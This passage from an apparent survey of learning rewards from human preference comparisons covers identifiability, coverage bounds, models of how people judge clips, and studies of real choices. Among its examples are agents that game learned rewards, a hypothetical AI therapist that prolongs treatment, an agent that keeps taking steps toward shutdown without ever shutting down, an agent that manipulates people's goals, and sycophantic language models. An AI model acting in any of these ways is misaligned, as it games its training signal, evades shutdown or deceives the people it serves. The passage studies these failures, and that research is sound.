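P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. With means of 3 and 1 and both standard deviations at 1, people choose A 92% of the time. Multiplying all four numbers by 10 changes nothing, and neither does adding a constant to the means. Fang and colleagues conclude that pairs can't determine the mean and spread. Strictly, their proof shows only that the overall level and the common scale are lost, and says nothing against learning that one answer divides opinion more than another. Bradley–Terry has a definite scale only because it assumes the same amount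 of noise for every answer.

Two extra labels per answer solve the problem. People say whether the answer is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2, 84% of people put an answer above the first, and 16% put it above the second. Then 0 must be one standard deviation below the mean and 2 must be one standard deviation above it, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 1. Thresholds such as "acceptable" and "excellent" would also provide a zero point, which choices don't. Fang and colleagues took the labels in their experiments from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so the gains they report don't show that people would apply the thresholds consistently.

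### Accurate rewards and bad policies

A reward can predict nearly all recorded choices and still lead to terrible behaviour. Suppose a robot has been recorded moving plates in three ways.

| Behaviour | Share of data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry carefully | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Carry quickly | 49.9% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Throw into the sink | 0.1% | −10 | 2 |

The learned reward is off by 12 for throwing, but throwing is so rare in the data that the average error there is only 0.012. If a tester draws random pairs of different behaviours from the data, the learned reward orders about 99.6% of them correctly. The policy with the highest learned reward throws every plate, so its average error is 12, which is 1,000 times the average error in the data because the policy throws 1,000 times as often.

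A KL penalty limits the damage if it is strong enough. With the data as the starting policy, the optimal policy throws 0.3% of plates when β is 1 and 97% when β is 0.1. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore evaluates a learned reward by the true reward of the policy it produces, rather than by its accuracy on the original data. Developers can't do this directly when nobody knows the true reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) noted that the reward needs to be accurate in states the agent has never visited, and suggested widening the training data or deferring to a person in unfamiliar cases.

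Accuracy can also mislead when there is plenty of data. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that even a reward that ranks every answer correctly can make training extremely slow. The usual algorithms learn from differences between the rewards of answers that the policy is likely to give. If those rewards are almost equal, the algorithm has little to go on. The minimum training time grows at least in proportion to

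(variance of the reward among the policy's answers)^(−1/3)

so reducing the variance by a factor of a million raises this minimum a hundredfold.

Conversely, a very inaccurate reward can train a model well. Suppose a reward gives the best of 100 answers a score of 1 and the other 99 a score of −1. It orders only 99 of the 4,950 pairs correctly, or 2%, but it separates the best answer from all the others. Because the variance of the reward depends on which answers a model is likely to give, a reward that works for one language model may be nearly useless for another. Razin and colleagues confirmed the main effects in experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. In some cases a learned reward led to better results than the true one, much as Christiano and colleagues had found with robots.

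### Sample bounds and the case for pessimism

Zhu and colleagues show that poor coverage can lead to a bad policy even when the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Their example has four actions, and each action's reward is the sum of its features' values.

| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First and second | −0.9 |
| 2 | First only | −1 |
| 3 | None | 0 |
| 4 | Second only | 0.1 |

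People compare actions 1 and 2 thousands of times, which gives a good estimate of the second feature's value. They compare actions 2 and 3 once, and this is the only evidence about the first feature. They choose action 2, the worse of the two, with probability 0.27. When they do, the fitted reward makes the first feature look good, and the policy picks action 1 or 2 when it should have picked action 4. The average loss stays above 0.1 no matter how often people compare actions 1 and 2.

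The remedy is pessimism, or judging each policy by the low end of the range of rewards consistent with the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes it as picking the option with the highest lower confidence bound. One comparison leaves a wide range for the first feature, so actions 1 and 2 look bad at the low end. Action 4 depends only on the well-measured second feature, so the pessimistic policy can choose it. In the plate example, throwing might have an estimated reward of 2 give or take 5, and careful carrying 1 give or take 0.1. The low ends are −3 and 0.9, so the robot carries the plates carefully.

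Zhu and colleagues proved that, for rewards that are weighted sums of d known features, a pessimistic policy learned from n choices satisfies

shortfall from the best policy ≤ C × Λ × √[(d + ln(1/δ)) / n]

with probability at least 1 − δ. Λ is large when the best policy relies on features that the comparisons rarely varied, and C depends on the range of the rewards. Halving the bound takes four times as many choices, and so does making up for a doubling of Λ. They also proved that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from constant factors. The guarantee needs good coverage of only the best policy, whereas ordinary reward maximisation needs good coverage of every policy the agent might choose.

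The bound is less useful for the neural networks that developers train. Zhu and colleagues extended their estimate of the error to nonlinear reward functions, but part of the bound then remains no matter how much data people provide. Computing an exact lower bound for a network's rewards may also be impractical. They suggest that the KL penalty in RLHF is a rough substitute for that lower bound, because it keeps the policy near answers the starting policy already tends to give. But the starting policy may often give an answer that nobody has compared with another, and the penalty doesn't discourage such answers.

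Long tasks make coverage harder. A task with ten decisions and two options at each has 1,024 possible trajectories. A thousand random trajectories would include each option at each decision about 500 times, but the best trajectory only about once. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proved lower bounds for choices between whole trajectories, to show that its requirement of trajectory coverage is necessary. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a guarantee that depends instead on coverage of individual steps and on constants for how well people's choices reveal the total reward.

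Methods that skip the separate reward network still need coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a worst-case limit for every method that learns only from previously recorded pairs, including direct preference optimisation. The limit depends on how well the policy that produced the recorded answers covers the desired policy. Collecting new choices about the current policy's answers can improve that coverage, as it did for Ibarz and colleagues' original agents.

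## Models of what people judge when they compare two pieces of behaviour

Most of the proofs about unlimited choices assumed that people compare clips by the rewards inside them. But a clip of one or two seconds usually stops midway through a task. If a clip ends with the table-clearing robot carrying a tall stack of plates towards the sink, a person might judge what the robot has achieved so far, which is nothing, whether it was sensible to carry so many plates, or how they expect the trip to end. These judgements can disagree, and a program that assumes the wrong one may learn the wrong reward.

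### Three ways to score a clip

Suppose a robot stands at a junction. In clip A it turns left, collects 1 point and enters a dead end, where the task finishes. In clip B it turns right, loses 1 point and stops beside a prize worth 10 points. The clip ends before the robot takes the prize, which would also finish the task.

The partial return is the sum of the rewards in the clip:

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

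If clip A scores 1 and clip B scores −1, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will choose B 12% of the time.

The regret of a segment is how far its behaviour falls short of the best available. Write V\*(s) for the total reward that the best policy would still collect from position s. If every action has a certain result,

regret = V\*(start) − [partial return + V\*(end)]

The best plan from the junction is to lose 1 and then take the prize, for a total of 9. Clip A earns 1 and no further reward can follow, so its regret is 8. Clip B has a regret of 0 because the robot is still on the best path. If people prefer the clip with less regret, they will choose B more than 99.9% of the time. Some papers use the cumulative advantage, which is regret with the sign reversed.

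The bootstrapped return adds the person's own estimate, V, of the reward still to come:

bootstrapped return = partial return + V(end)

Someone who expects the robot to take the prize gives clip A a score of 1 and clip B a score of −1 + 10 = 9, so they too will choose B more than 99.9% of the time. Unlike V\*, the estimate V can be wrong.

Regret and bootstrapped return give the same prediction here because both clips start at the junction and the person's estimate is correct. Now suppose that in clip C the robot starts beside the prize and loses 1 point by wandering off, and would lose another by going back. In clip D, it collects the only point available in a corridor. Clip C has the higher bootstrapped return (8 against 1), but also the higher regret (2 against 0). People who judge by bootstrapped return will choose C 99.9% of the time, and people who judge by regret will choose D 88%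 of the time.

The three scores give the same predictions if both clips start in the same place and run to the end of the task, and nothing depends on chance. Developers could therefore avoid the problem by showing complete trajectories, but those take much longer to watch.

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) calls partial return and regret the two mainstream models, and *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) uses both.

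### Judging decisions

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed regret because partial return doesn't account for where a clip starts and ends. In one of their examples, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape carries a penalty, so the first car has the higher partial return. In chess, where the only reward comes at the end, nearly all clips have the same partial return. The same happens when a robot gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2, but their regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret model predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

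Partial return also favours a clip in which someone buys a lottery ticket and happens to win. To remove the effect of luck, Knox and colleagues used a more general formula:

regret = Σ [V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t)]

Here Q\*(s_t, a_t) is the average total reward after taking action a_t in position s_t and behaving as well as possible from then on. Because it is an average, buying a losing lottery ticket has the same regret as buying a winning one from the same lottery.

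If people choose based on regret, an unlimited number of their choices provably reveals the best policies for the environment in which they made them, even if they never choose inconsistently. Regret can't fall below zero, and only clips containing nothing but the best actions reach zero. People who choose consistently always prefer those clips to worse ones, so their choices show which actions are best in every situation.

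Error-free choices based on partial return don't always reveal whether a gamble is worth taking, because they don't show the sizes of reward differences. Choices based on regret do reveal this, but only if people choose strangely. Suppose a robot can play safe and get 0, or gamble on an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is better on average, so a person who judges by regret must prefer watching the robot gamble and lose 10 to watching it play safe. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

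Tasks that can end early cause a different problem, which remains even if people's choices are noisy. If a robot gets a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal, it should hurry. Adding 2 to every reward gives it +1 per step, so it should never reach the goal. Choices between clips of equal length can't distinguish the two reward functions, because the added constant changes both clips' totals by the same amount. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason researchers often make every episode the same length.

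If people compare clips of a single step and choose by partial return, their choices also give no information about how heavily to discount later rewards. This matters for language models because developers usually treat a whole answer as one step.

The regret model has the disadvantage of assuming that people know what the best behaviour would be. Knox and colleagues acknowledged that this assumption is less realistic when people lack expertise. People often want help from AI because they don't know the best way to do something. *SP3O* (2026) objects that knowing the best behaviour requires understanding everything that could happen in the environment. Its own model is a compromise in which people need to understand only what follows from the policy they are watching, which they can partly learn from the clips.

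### Credit for getting closer

Suppose people look ahead and nearly always choose clip B, but the program fitting the reward assumes they judge by partial return. Because their choices are so consistent, the program will give B 8 points more than A, although B actually has 2 fewer. Neither clip shows the prize, so the program has to assign the extra 10 points to something else, such as the approach to the prize.

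Christiano and colleagues' learned rewards anticipated later success, which Marklund and Van Roy take as a sign that people look ahead. This evidence is weak, because the choices in the relevant experiment came from a simulated chooser that added up the rewards within each clip. The anticipation probably had another cause, such as the network's difficulty in learning which moment of a clip had earned the reward.

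The consequences of the mistake depend on how people look ahead. The table shows what a program that assumes partial return would learn from unlimited comparisons of single steps, with the reward after the end of the task set to 0.

| Step | True reward | Learned if people judge by regret | Learned if people judge by bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect 1 point and enter the dead end | 1 | −8 | 1 |
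| Pay 1 to reach the prize | −1 | 0 | 9 |
| Wait beside the prize, at a cost of 1 | −1 | −1 | 9 |
| Take the prize | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If people judge by regret, the best plan is still to approach the prize and take it, because the alternatives score less than 0. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) proved more generally that the best policies stay the same when a program learns the advantages exactly and uses them as rewards. This is a form of safe reward shaping, with V\* as the potential. It can make learning easier, since the best next action always has the highest immediate reward. In simulations, agents learned faster from these rewards than from the true reward. Knox and colleagues think this may explain why the partial return assumption works so well in practice even if people don't choose that way.

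If people judge by bootstrapped return, the agent gets 9 points every time it waits beside the prize and 10 points once for taking it, so it waits forever. Regret avoids this by subtracting the value of the starting position, so an agent that was already beside the prize gets no credit for still being there.

Even with regret, adding the same error to every learned reward can change what the agent does. If the numbers in the regret column were all 2 points too high, waiting would earn 1 point a step and the agent would again wait forever. If they were all 10 points too low, the agent would choose the dead end, because one step at −18 gives a higher total than two steps at −10.

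Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 simulated runs on 90 small grid worlds, using a program that chose between clips by regret. They compared agents that treated the learned advantages as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest advantage. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether an agent could gain points by going round in a loop. Including clips that continue after the task has ended, with no further reward, brought the overall level of the learned advantages closer to the right one, but not exactly to it. Knox and colleagues warned that agents often still had an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing the task.

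They also used regret to reinterpret the training of chatbots. Developers usually train a language model to maximise the score of each answer separately, even though the conversation may continue. This is hard to justify if the score covers only the reward within the answer. But if people judge by regret, they may prefer an answer that asks a useful question to one that guesses, because they expect the question to lead to a better conversation. The score then accounts for later turns, so choosing the best-scoring answer each time is the right policy. The training procedure is the same under both interpretations. However, this argument assumes that people can foresee how a conversation will go.

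### Means mistaken for ends

The agent that waits beside the prize treats a means as an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) showed in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that a small error of this kind can ruin an agent's behaviour.

The example has three states. In the common state, the agent receives no reward, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. A successful attempt takes the agent to the instrumental goal, where it receives a reward of −1 per step. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, where it receives a large reward M and then returns to the common state.

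Suppose ε is 1/15 and M is 20. An agent that always tries to move spends 15 of every 17 steps in the common state and one in each of the others, so it earns (20 − 1)/17, or about 1.1 per step. A state's value is how good its prospects are compared with the common state's, if the agent behaves as well as possible. The table shows what happens if a learned reward is value alone, or 85% true reward and 15% value.

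| | True reward | Value used as reward | 85% true reward, 15% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.8 | 1.7 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.9 | 19.8 |
| Average per step if the agent keeps moving | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Average per step if it stays at the instrumental goal | −1 | 16.8 | 1.7 |

Under both learned rewards, the agent scores highest by staying at the instrumental goal, which gives the worst possible true average reward. The mixed reward causes this failure even though it ranks the terminal goal far above everything else. With these numbers, a mix containing about 13% value is enough to cause it. Marklund and colleagues proved that any fixed share of value, however small, causes the same failure if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

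They also proved that the usual learning method can learn value instead of reward. This happens if people compare single steps from the same state and judge them by bootstrapped return, while the program assumes they judge by partial return and assigns rewards to states. With longer clips, the program learns a mixture of reward and value.

An environment is vulnerable if the agent can only rarely reach the desired state but can easily stay in an unrewarding state on the way to it. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and finishing the level ends the game. Marklund and colleagues point out that one of Ibarz and colleagues' agents stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

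They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment often starts by asking patients to resist a compulsion for a minute or so, then gradually extends the time. A reward learned from comparisons of therapy transcripts might give points for each short success. A cured patient leaves, so the AI could score more by repeating the first exercise forever. In another of their examples, people want an agent to shut down, and the learned reward gives it credit for steps towards shutdown. The agent then has a reason to keep taking those steps instead of shutting down.

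The therapist and shutdown examples are hypothetical, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to be the exact mixtures in their theorem. They also expect a well-intentioned company to notice and correct such a therapist, although the corrected system might then put too much weight on a different intermediate step. Learning a reward from choices doesn't necessarily prevent the kind of mistake that the CoastRunners designers made when they specified a reward by hand.

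### Separating goals from beliefs

People who look ahead can also be wrong about what will happen. Critch and Krueger give the example of a doctor, Alice, who prescribes penicillin for an ear infection to Charlie, who has had severe allergic reactions to it. If her intern, Bob, knows about the reactions and assumes that Alice's beliefs are correct, he must conclude either that she wants to harm Charlie or that Charlie is no longer allergic. It is more likely that she doesn't know about the allergy. Critch and Krueger warn that an AI system that can't allow for mistaken beliefs will interpret people as wanting to fail. They also see a danger in systems that infer beliefs well, because such a system could acquire a great deal of human knowledge this way and become too powerful for people to stop.

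Marklund and Van Roy propose that a program learn the reward r and the person's expectations V separately, by fitting the bootstrapped return to the person's choices. Comparing two clips that end in the same place makes this possible, because V is the same for both and cancels. For example, if people compare two routes to the prize with penalties of 1 and 3, their choices depend only on the penalties. Once the program has learned the rewards, it can use other comparisons to work out how much people expect to gain from each place.

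Suppose a sheet of glass blocks the prize at the end of clip B, but the person hasn't noticed it and still chooses B. A program based on partial return gives the robot credit for approaching the glass. If a program based on cumulative advantage includes the glass in its model, it treats the person as aware of the glass too, and so infers that standing beside it is valuable. A program based on bootstrapped return can attribute the choice to a mistaken expectation of 10 points, and still learn that the approach loses 1 point. A robot whose model included the glass would then turn left and collect the 1 point in clip A.

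Marklund and Van Roy based this proposal on two axioms. The first, the reward representation axiom, is that some reward function describes the person's preferences between complete futures, including uncertain ones. They prefer whichever future has more expected reward in the long run. The second, the alignment axiom, is that the person judges a clip by imagining how it would continue. They imagine this using some policy and some rules for the environment, whether or not these are correct, and prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the futures that would follow it.

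The alignment theorem shows that if the axioms hold, there is a pair (r, V) whose bootstrapped returns rank all clips as the person does. In every such pair, r ranks complete futures as the person does. The program therefore doesn't need information about the person's beliefs or whether they are correct. In the proof, those beliefs change V but only add a constant to r, which doesn't affect how r ranks futures.

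The theorem also allows for inconsistent choices. If people choose the clip they prefer more than half the time, unlimited comparisons of clips of every length are enough to learn what they want. Even error-free choices are enough, because long clips can mix good and bad moments in different proportions, much as lotteries mix outcomes with different probabilities. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, short clips are enough.

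Marklund and Van Roy tested the method with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach one corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could leave the grid at one edge and reappear at the opposite one, so she overestimated the other corners. The program recovered the same reward from both people's choices. It needed about 15,000 choices from each for a typical error of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a lot for 25 squares, but the researchers had made the problem harder by leaving out pairs of clips that ended in the same square. Learning was faster when they used only such pairs, and slower when the simulated people had larger expectations about the future. Both simulated people followed the bootstrapped return model exactly, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work with real people's choices.

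The next table shows whether, according to Marklund and Van Roy, a program with unlimited data would learn a reward that matches the person's goals. For the middle row, they assume the program knows how the environment works.

| How the person judges | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes cumulative advantage | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
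| Cumulative advantage | Only if the person's beliefs are correct | Only if the person's beliefs are correct | Only if the person's beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return works for someone who judges by partial return, because the program can set V to zero everywhere, but cumulative advantage doesn't work for that person. Suppose a robot in a good place loses a tiny amount of reward when it stays and none when it leaves, but loses 1 for every step in the bad place next door. Someone who compares one-step clips only by their reward will tend to prefer the clip of the robot leaving. A program that takes this as a judgement about the whole future will send the robot to the bad place.

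The middle row shows the limits of bootstrapped return, which fails along with the other two models if people judge decisions and have false beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a term for the starting position, which would let the model cover choices based on regret when the result of each action is certain. A more flexible model would probably need more data.

The theorem also requires the person to expect the effects of any clip to fade eventually, so it doesn't directly cover irreversible harm. It assumes that the person sees everything relevant in the clip, unlike the people who thought OpenAI's simulated hand was grasping an object. In the model, people don't learn about the environment from the clips they watch, but someone who saw the robot bump into the glass would presumably change their mind about clip B.

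### Separating goals from errors

Marklund and Van Roy's method can attribute a bad choice to a false belief, but it still assumes that people tend to choose the clip whose imagined future they prefer. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what can be learned about people's goals without any such assumption.

They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including the person's biases and mistakes. If π is the person's policy, an explanation of their behaviour is any pair for which

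p(R) = π

Suppose someone always chooses clip B, in which the agent gets a prize. They may want the prize and choose well, want to avoid it and always choose the clip they like less, or choose B out of habit regardless of what they want. More observations of the same kind can't rule out any of these explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for every reward and every policy, there is a planner, meaning a way of turning rewards into behaviour, that produces that policy from that reward. An agent that knew everything about how people behave but nothing about their planners couldn't rule out doing at least half as badly as the worst possible case.

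Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring simpler explanations, which is how scientists usually reject absurd ones, doesn't rule out the seemingly absurd explanation that someone always chooses what they like less. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds almost nothing to the program, so a person's real goals and their exact opposite are about equally simple. The explanation that people are perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do is also simple.

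A realistic explanation is probably more complicated than that, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. For example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number can change how much people are willing to pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support the claim with examples like this one, evidence that people disagree about what is rational, and the long history of failed attempts to find a simple theory, but they don't prove that every realistic explanation is complicated.

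They also give a less absurd example of opposite goals leading to the same action. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want to win his money and have concluded that her hand is probably better. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that his hand is better. Seeing how she reasons could show which goal she has, as long as we know what each step of the reasoning means. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would also help, but only if we assume that she then acts sensibly.

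Preference learning depends on what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which define what counts as acting well and can't come from observation alone. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people choose the option they value more at least half the time, which rules out someone who always chooses what they like less. Marklund and Van Roy's alignment axiom also rules out such a person, but it allows for mistaken expectations. Neither can correct a consistent mistake about what is in the behaviour being compared. For example, if people regularly mistake confident answers for correct ones, the program will learn to reward confidence.

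More detailed assumptions allow a program to recognise more kinds of error. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman's *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) allows for false beliefs and for preferences that change over time. In one experiment, people explained in writing why a character had walked to a particular place to eat. The same three kinds of explanation ranked as most likely for the program and for the people, and both ranked preferences and false beliefs above inconsistency over time. This suggests that the program's assumptions resemble the ones people make about each other, but such assumptions could still be wrong.

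*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) argues that we can deduce what a person wants if we know both how they behave and how rational they are. This can't be true of everyone, since a person who acted purely out of habit would do the same things whatever they wanted. But the argument shows why a good model of human error would be valuable.

Mistakes about people's goals become more dangerous if the agent can influence their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent that could manipulate people into pursuing a goal that is easy to satisfy. Suppose that leaving people alone would score 10 points by their present goals, while manipulating them would score 9.5 by those goals and 100 by the new one. If the agent assigns even a 1% probability to people having wanted the new goal all along, the expected score from manipulation is 0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01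 × 100, or about 10.4, so the agent manipulates them.

Developers can also try to make people's choices fit a preference model's assumptions, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) did by training people to judge clips in a particular way.

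## Studies of how people actually choose

A choice model's prediction for each pair of clips depends on what the person choosing wants. To test such a model on people, researchers usually teach everyone the same scoring system first.

### The delivery van

Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to compare short routes taken by a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep costs $50, and either one ends the trip. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. Roadblocks add $1 to the cost and coins take $1 off. Participants learned these rules by driving the van themselves, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips.

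Knox and colleagues dropped 58 people who did poorly in a quiz on the rules, and another 35 who had preferred a clip with a sheep collision to one without. That left 50 people and 1,812 choices. They calculated the partial return and the regret of every clip, and measured how well each predicted the choices. A model that always predicts an even split has a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. The loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, so regret improved on guessing by about 1.7 times as much. Very roughly, the losses correspond to probabilities of 54% and 57% for the choices people made, which are both low. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to choose the clip that improved the van's prospects more.

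Regret was also the better assumption for learning a reward. With 18 to 90 choices, it led to near-optimal driving more often than partial return did, and with 181 or more, both always led to near-optimal driving. But partial return did this well only after Knox and colleagues added 375 comparisons to the first round of data. With the first round alone, it produced vans that drove worse than at random. They chose the new comparisons to fix this, and included clips that ended at different times.

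The researchers picked many of the pairs because the two models disagreed on them, so the results don't show how much the choice of model matters for ordinary pairs. Every move also had a guaranteed result, so the data can't show whether people were judging the driver's decisions or where the van ended up.

### Changing the chooser to suit the model

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* used the same delivery task to test whether people's choices can be made to fit a preference model better, instead of changing the model to fit their choices. It tried three methods. The first showed each clip's partial return or regret beside the clip. The second taught people to calculate one of these quantities and gave them practice comparisons with feedback. The third changed only the wording of the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate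 outcomes?" for partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

The table shows the share of choices each model predicted correctly, first for a control group and then for people the researchers had tried to influence towards that model.

| Method | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
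| Train people on the same task | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Train people, then switch to a new task | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Reword the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the quantity had the largest overall effect, but it is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate regret would already have the reward. Training is practical, but it failed for regret when people had to switch to a new task. The researchers suspect fatigue, because people trained on regret found it harder to concentrate than people trained on partial return. Rewording the question takes almost no effort, but it had a statistically significant effect only for partial return. In a version of the task with random teleports, neither of the two tested wordings significantly moved people towards the intended model.

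In all four control groups, regret predicted choices better than partial return did. This supports Knox and colleagues' original finding, although some of the same researchers ran both studies with the same kind of task.

These methods aim to change how people answer without changing what they want, much as a survey designer might explain what a question means. But people trained on partial return had to ignore how promising the van's position looked, and not all of them accepted this. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed with the rule) to 7 (always agreed), they averaged 4.2, compared with 6.3 for people trained on regret. Some of their choices presumably reflected the rule instead of their own judgement. If the model left out part of a real task, training could teach people to ignore that part too.

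Getting people to follow a preference model more closely also didn't guarantee a better reward. People trained on partial return followed that model much more closely than the control group, but the rewards learned from their choices led to worse driving. The researchers attribute this to the model's limitations, such as that it can't determine the level of the reward. As in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people were choosing by a goal the researchers had given them rather than their own.

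### Differences that are hard to see

Suppose people compare two programs that work equally well in a demonstration, but one has a security hole that would take an hour to find. Their choices will split about evenly, and the Bradley–Terry model will conclude that the programs are about equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, separates comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value from comparisons that are hard because the difference is hidden. In Xing's model,

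ln(odds of choosing A over B) = η + β × (value of A − value of B)

where the values are what people would conclude after careful thought. The attention multiplier β is small when the difference is hard to notice, and η covers habits such as favouring the answer on the left. If η is zero, a difference of 4 with β at 0.1 produces a 60–40 split, and so does a difference of 0.4 with β at 1. More choices of the same kind can't distinguish the two cases, because they reveal only the product.

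Hidden differences are also expensive to learn about. Even if β is known, finding out which of two options is better, with an error rate of at most α, takes at least

n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

choices, where δ is the size of the difference. For a difference of 1 and an error rate of 5%, the minimum is 4 choices when β is 1 and 324 when β is 0.1.

If β is the same for every pair, the learned scores are only compressed, but if β varies between pairs, the ranking can be wrong even when most people choose correctly in every pair. In Xing's example, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0.

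| Pair | True difference | β | Share choosing the better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

If people compare each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their total number of wins. In 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 60 + 60 = 120 times and B wins 40 + 88 = 128 times. The fitted scores are about 1.0 for A, 1.1 for B and 0 for C, so a policy trained on them would produce B. B scores highest because its advantage over C is easy to see.

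Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two language models and vote for one. Xing left out ties and rarely compared pairs, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Xing then split the log odds of one model beating another into a part that a single score for each model could explain and a cyclic part that no set of scores could, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The example above also has a cyclic part.

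The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total, measured by squared log odds. Chance would produce some inconsistency, so Xing simulated votes that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. In these simulations, the cyclic part averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% only one time in 20. The excess in the real votes is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008), though the evidence was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). The excess is also small, so single scores still describe these votes well.

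The votes also don't show that limited attention caused the cycles. Different people voted on different prompts, and one model may be better at code while another is better at poetry. Pooling such votes can create cycles even if every voter is fully attentive.

Xing suggests recording how long people take to decide. In an older experiment, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times therefore give some information about the size of a difference, while a single choice gives hardly any. But pairs in this task were difficult because the two bars were about equally close to the target. A person who overlooks a security hole may decide quickly, so response times might not reveal the cases that matter most.

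### Agreement and flattery

If careful checking takes effort, people may reward qualities that are easy to see, such as confidence, polish or agreement with their own views. A language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear is called sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined whether people's choices encourage it.

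"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset that Anthropic collected from paid workers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A statistical model then predicted the workers' choices from these features alone. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

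With other features held equal, matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of a win, though not always the best. Truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so the dataset contains a mild preference for agreement among many other preferences.

Sharma and colleagues also directly tested how people choose between truth and agreement. They collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowd-workers two answers to a user who believed one of the misconceptions. One answer corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed persuasively. The workers, who couldn't look anything up, usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. The reward model used to train Claude 2 was itself trained partly on human choices, and it scored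 the agreeing answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

This part of the study tests persuasion more than flattery, because the workers didn't necessarily share the misconception. The researchers had also selected each agreeing answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so it was far more persuasive than a typical wrong answer of the time. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites experiments on users whose own views were at stake, in which they rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and were more willing to use them again.

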